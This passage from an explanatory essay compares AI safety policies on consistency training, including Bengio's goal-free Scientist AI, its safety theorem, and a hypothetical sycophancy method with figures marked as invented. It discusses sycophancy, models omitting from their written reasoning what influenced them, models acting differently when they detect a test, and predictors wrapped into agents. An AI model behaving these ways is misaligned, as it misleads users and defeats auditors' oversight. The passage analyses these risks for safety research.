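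This result came from prompting rather than training, and the researchers call it only a small bit of evidence. It counts against the hope that training on a few kinds of consistency will also improve the others. But it is encouraging for testers, because a check that developers leave out of training may still reveal errors.

Fluri and colleagues do not object to training for consistency, so a policy of measuring it without training for it goes further than they do. The policy requires developers not to optimize models to pass the checks, which is hard because the results are useful only if developers act on them. A company that builds ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest contradictions is already selecting for passing the checks, though more weakly than training would. Passing is also weak evidence that a model is accurate, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge.

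### Build a predictor that has no goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants very consistent beliefs in a different kind of system, one that explains the world without acting in it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose this system, which they call *Scientist AI*, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that dangerous agency depends on intelligence, *affordances* (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and restricts the actions to reporting probabilities.

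It has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data and weighs them by how probable they are. An *inference machine* then uses the weighted theories to answer questions. Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge will hold a 40-tonne lorry. The world model gives a probability of 0.8 to the theory that the steel is sound and 0.2 to the theory that it has a hidden crack. If the bridge would hold with probability 0.99 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, the answer is

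0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.89.

The system outputs 0.89, and the engineer decides whether to close the bridge. An assistant trained on people's approval might have learned that engineers like to hear "yes". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces both sycophancy and unintended goals to this kind of training, which makes models "care" about the effects of what they write. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build the system. LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

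Consistency has a safety role in this design. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X contradicts itself, its probability is zero and the division is undefined, so any output would satisfy the training objective equally well. A system with hidden aims could then choose whichever output served those aims. The 2025 paper therefore proposes that the system reject contradictory questions, so that each remaining question has exactly one correct probability.

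Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a more formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Before training, a program would rewrite most text as a record of who claimed what. "The bridge is sound" in an inspector's report becomes "the inspector wrote that the bridge is sound", which is true even if the inspector was wrong. Whether the bridge is sound becomes a separate, unobserved fact, and the predictor has to estimate its probability. CCS failed because it could not distinguish "this is true" from "Alice believes this", and this separation addresses that problem. But the rewriting program doesn't exist yet, and the paper assumes without proof that the distinction will carry over to subjects where the data contain few verified facts.

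Training then removes inconsistencies between the predictor's probabilities and the data. This training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the effects of releasing a prediction can never influence which predictor training produces. Suppose a system forecasts that a bank will fail, and the forecast causes a run that makes the bank fail. Rewarding the system for being right would reward it for causing the failure. Under the 2026 design, the predictor can foresee the run, but training doesn't reward it for causing one.

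The central theorem bounds the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If all possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The theorem compares predictors with similar scores because rarity among *all* predictors would offer little reassurance. Accurate predictors are also very rare, and training finds them anyway.

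Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a catastrophe would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. They haven't measured either number for a real system. The proof doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or most of the difficulty of finding information that a model contains but can't express in words.

The proposal rests on the premise that knowledge and goals can be kept apart, and its critics have concentrated on how easily someone could join them again:

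1. Ask the predictor which action would be most likely to achieve a goal.
2. Carry out that action.
3. Add the result to the next question and repeat.

The loop is an agent, although the predictor inside it has no goals. The 2025 paper concedes this and warns that a user could build such an agent on purpose or by accident. Even a single answer might lead to an agent. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks how to cure cancer and receives a plan that includes building an agent to do it.

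In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter replied that being able to choose *not* to build the loop makes an important difference. A system trained to achieve outcomes doesn't offer that choice. The point is correct but incomplete, because it leaves the choice to the system's owners, and many of them will want agents. Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of the predictor estimate the harm from each answer or action and block the risky ones. They also call for laws and treaties, because technical measures can't stop an owner from removing the safeguard.

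LawZero's position has since moved closer to its critics'. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 theorem doesn't establish that, because it covers only the predictor, not agents built on top of it. Wiblin also reports a worry that other companies are advancing so fast and spending so much that a Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

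### Accept a method only if safety gains more than ability

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask researchers to measure how much any safety method improves both the safety score and scores that track general ability. They call the gain in general ability a *capabilities externality*. They observe that greater intelligence can make a system either safer or more dangerous, so a method that improves a safety score only by making the model smarter has an uncertain overall effect on safety.

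Researchers can judge how much of a safety gain is real by comparing the new model with ordinary ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of image classifiers. More accurate classifiers also tend to be better at *anomaly detection*, or noticing that an image is unlike anything in their training data. A new method therefore counts as safety progress only if its classifier detects anomalies better than other classifiers *of the same accuracy*. More cautious researchers can also require that the method leave general ability roughly unchanged.

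Truthfulness is one of their examples. They divide it into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advise safety researchers to work on the last two, because greater accuracy is a gain in general ability. Consistency methods vary widely by this standard. ScPO fails because its whole purpose is to make models better at mathematics. Deductive closure training is a doubtful case because it made a model better at judging facts. OPCT does well when it targets sycophancy, because nearly all of its benefit came from the model resisting the user.

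The rule depends on others supplying the general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika see no shortage of people working on that, and suggest that safety researchers wait and use what the rest of the field produces. Critics of the rule can reply that developers will make their models more consistent whatever safety researchers do, because customers dislike products that contradict themselves. If so, a safety researcher who brings the gain in ability slightly forward does little harm. Pres and colleagues note that OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o after its flattery annoyed users. Bengio and colleagues describe fierce competition among AI companies, driven by the enormous commercial value of the best systems.

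However, if a company would have discovered the same method a year later, publishing it today brings both its safety benefits and its risks forward by a year. The argument that companies would develop the method anyway makes the decision less important, but it isn't a reason to publish. It is a better argument for working on problems that companies have less commercial reason to solve. For example, a customer can see when a chatbot flatters her, but she is unlikely to notice that its written reasoning no longer includes what influenced its answer.

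One weakness of the rule is that it doesn't specify how to compare a point of safety with a point of ability, or what to do when one measure of safety improves and another gets worse.

### One method under all five policies

The policies conflict over a hypothetical method that cuts sycophancy by 20 points, raises a reasoning score by 2 and lowers acknowledgement of cues by 15. These figures are invented.

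| Measure (invented figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that give in to a user's misleading hint | 40% | 20% |
| Reasoning score | 70% | 72% |
| Share of those answers that acknowledge the hint | 60% | 45% |

Training made hidden influence rarer, even though the model now acknowledges the hint in a smaller share of the answers that give in to it. Before training, 40 answers in 100 gave in to the hint, and 16 of those didn't mention it. After training, 20 gave in, and 11 of those didn't mention it. The trained model is better for a user who wants good answers but worse for an auditor who relies on written reasoning. More than half of the remaining failures now leave out the hint, and the model may have learned to omit other influences as well.

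Researchers who follow Pres and colleagues' recommendation to train and test would probably keep the method but fix it before release. They could reward the model for naming the real influence in its reasoning, or switch to rate matching. They would also want to know whether the model now hides things when it detects a possible test.

The LessWrong commenter would presumably keep the trained model in the laboratory and not treat the fall in sycophancy as a reason to release it. It would be a useful model organism because it is pleasant to talk to and its answers include less about what influences them.

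Anyone who wants to keep consistency as a test would object to how the developers got the results in the first row of the table. If the developers trained the model on pairs of prompts with and without a hint, a test made of similar pairs can no longer show whether the model has firmer beliefs or has only learned to ignore hints. Those who object would want results from checks that weren't used in training.

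From Bengio's point of view, the method treats a symptom, because the model is still an assistant trained to please people and now does so more subtly. He might want a separate predictor to check its answers, but would put most of the effort into building a system with no incentive to flatter anyone.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule leads to different conclusions depending on whether safety is measured by sycophancy or by acknowledgement. Suppose that, among ordinary models, each extra point on the reasoning test goes with 1.5 points less sycophancy. The method's 2-point gain in reasoning would then account for 3 points of the 20-point drop in sycophancy, and the other 17 would count as progress on safety. But if acknowledgement is the measure, the method makes the model more capable and less safe, so it fails the rule.

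Changing one figure at a time shows what each policy is sensitive to.

| Policy | Figures as given | No loss of acknowledgement | Reasoning up 10 instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and test | Fix, then release | Release if the other tests are clean | Fix, then release |
| Research only | Keep in the laboratory | Keep in the laboratory | Keep in the laboratory |
| Measure only | Don't train | Don't train | Don't train |
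| Predictor without goals | Build a different system | Build a different system | Build a different system |
| Safety must gain more | Depends on the safety measure | Accept | Reject, if ability must stay roughly unchanged |

In the last column, the gain in reasoning would account for 15 of the 20 points, leaving only 5 as progress on safety. Pres and colleagues might welcome the larger gain in reasoning, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would see it as a drawback.

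Three of the rows never change, so better measurements of this method would not settle the argument with people who hold those views. The LessWrong commenter might reconsider if experiments showed that consistency training leaves a model's goals as loose as before. Supporters of measurement would need evidence that a check still catches errors after developers train on it, and Bengio would need a reason to think a system trained to please people can be trusted at all.
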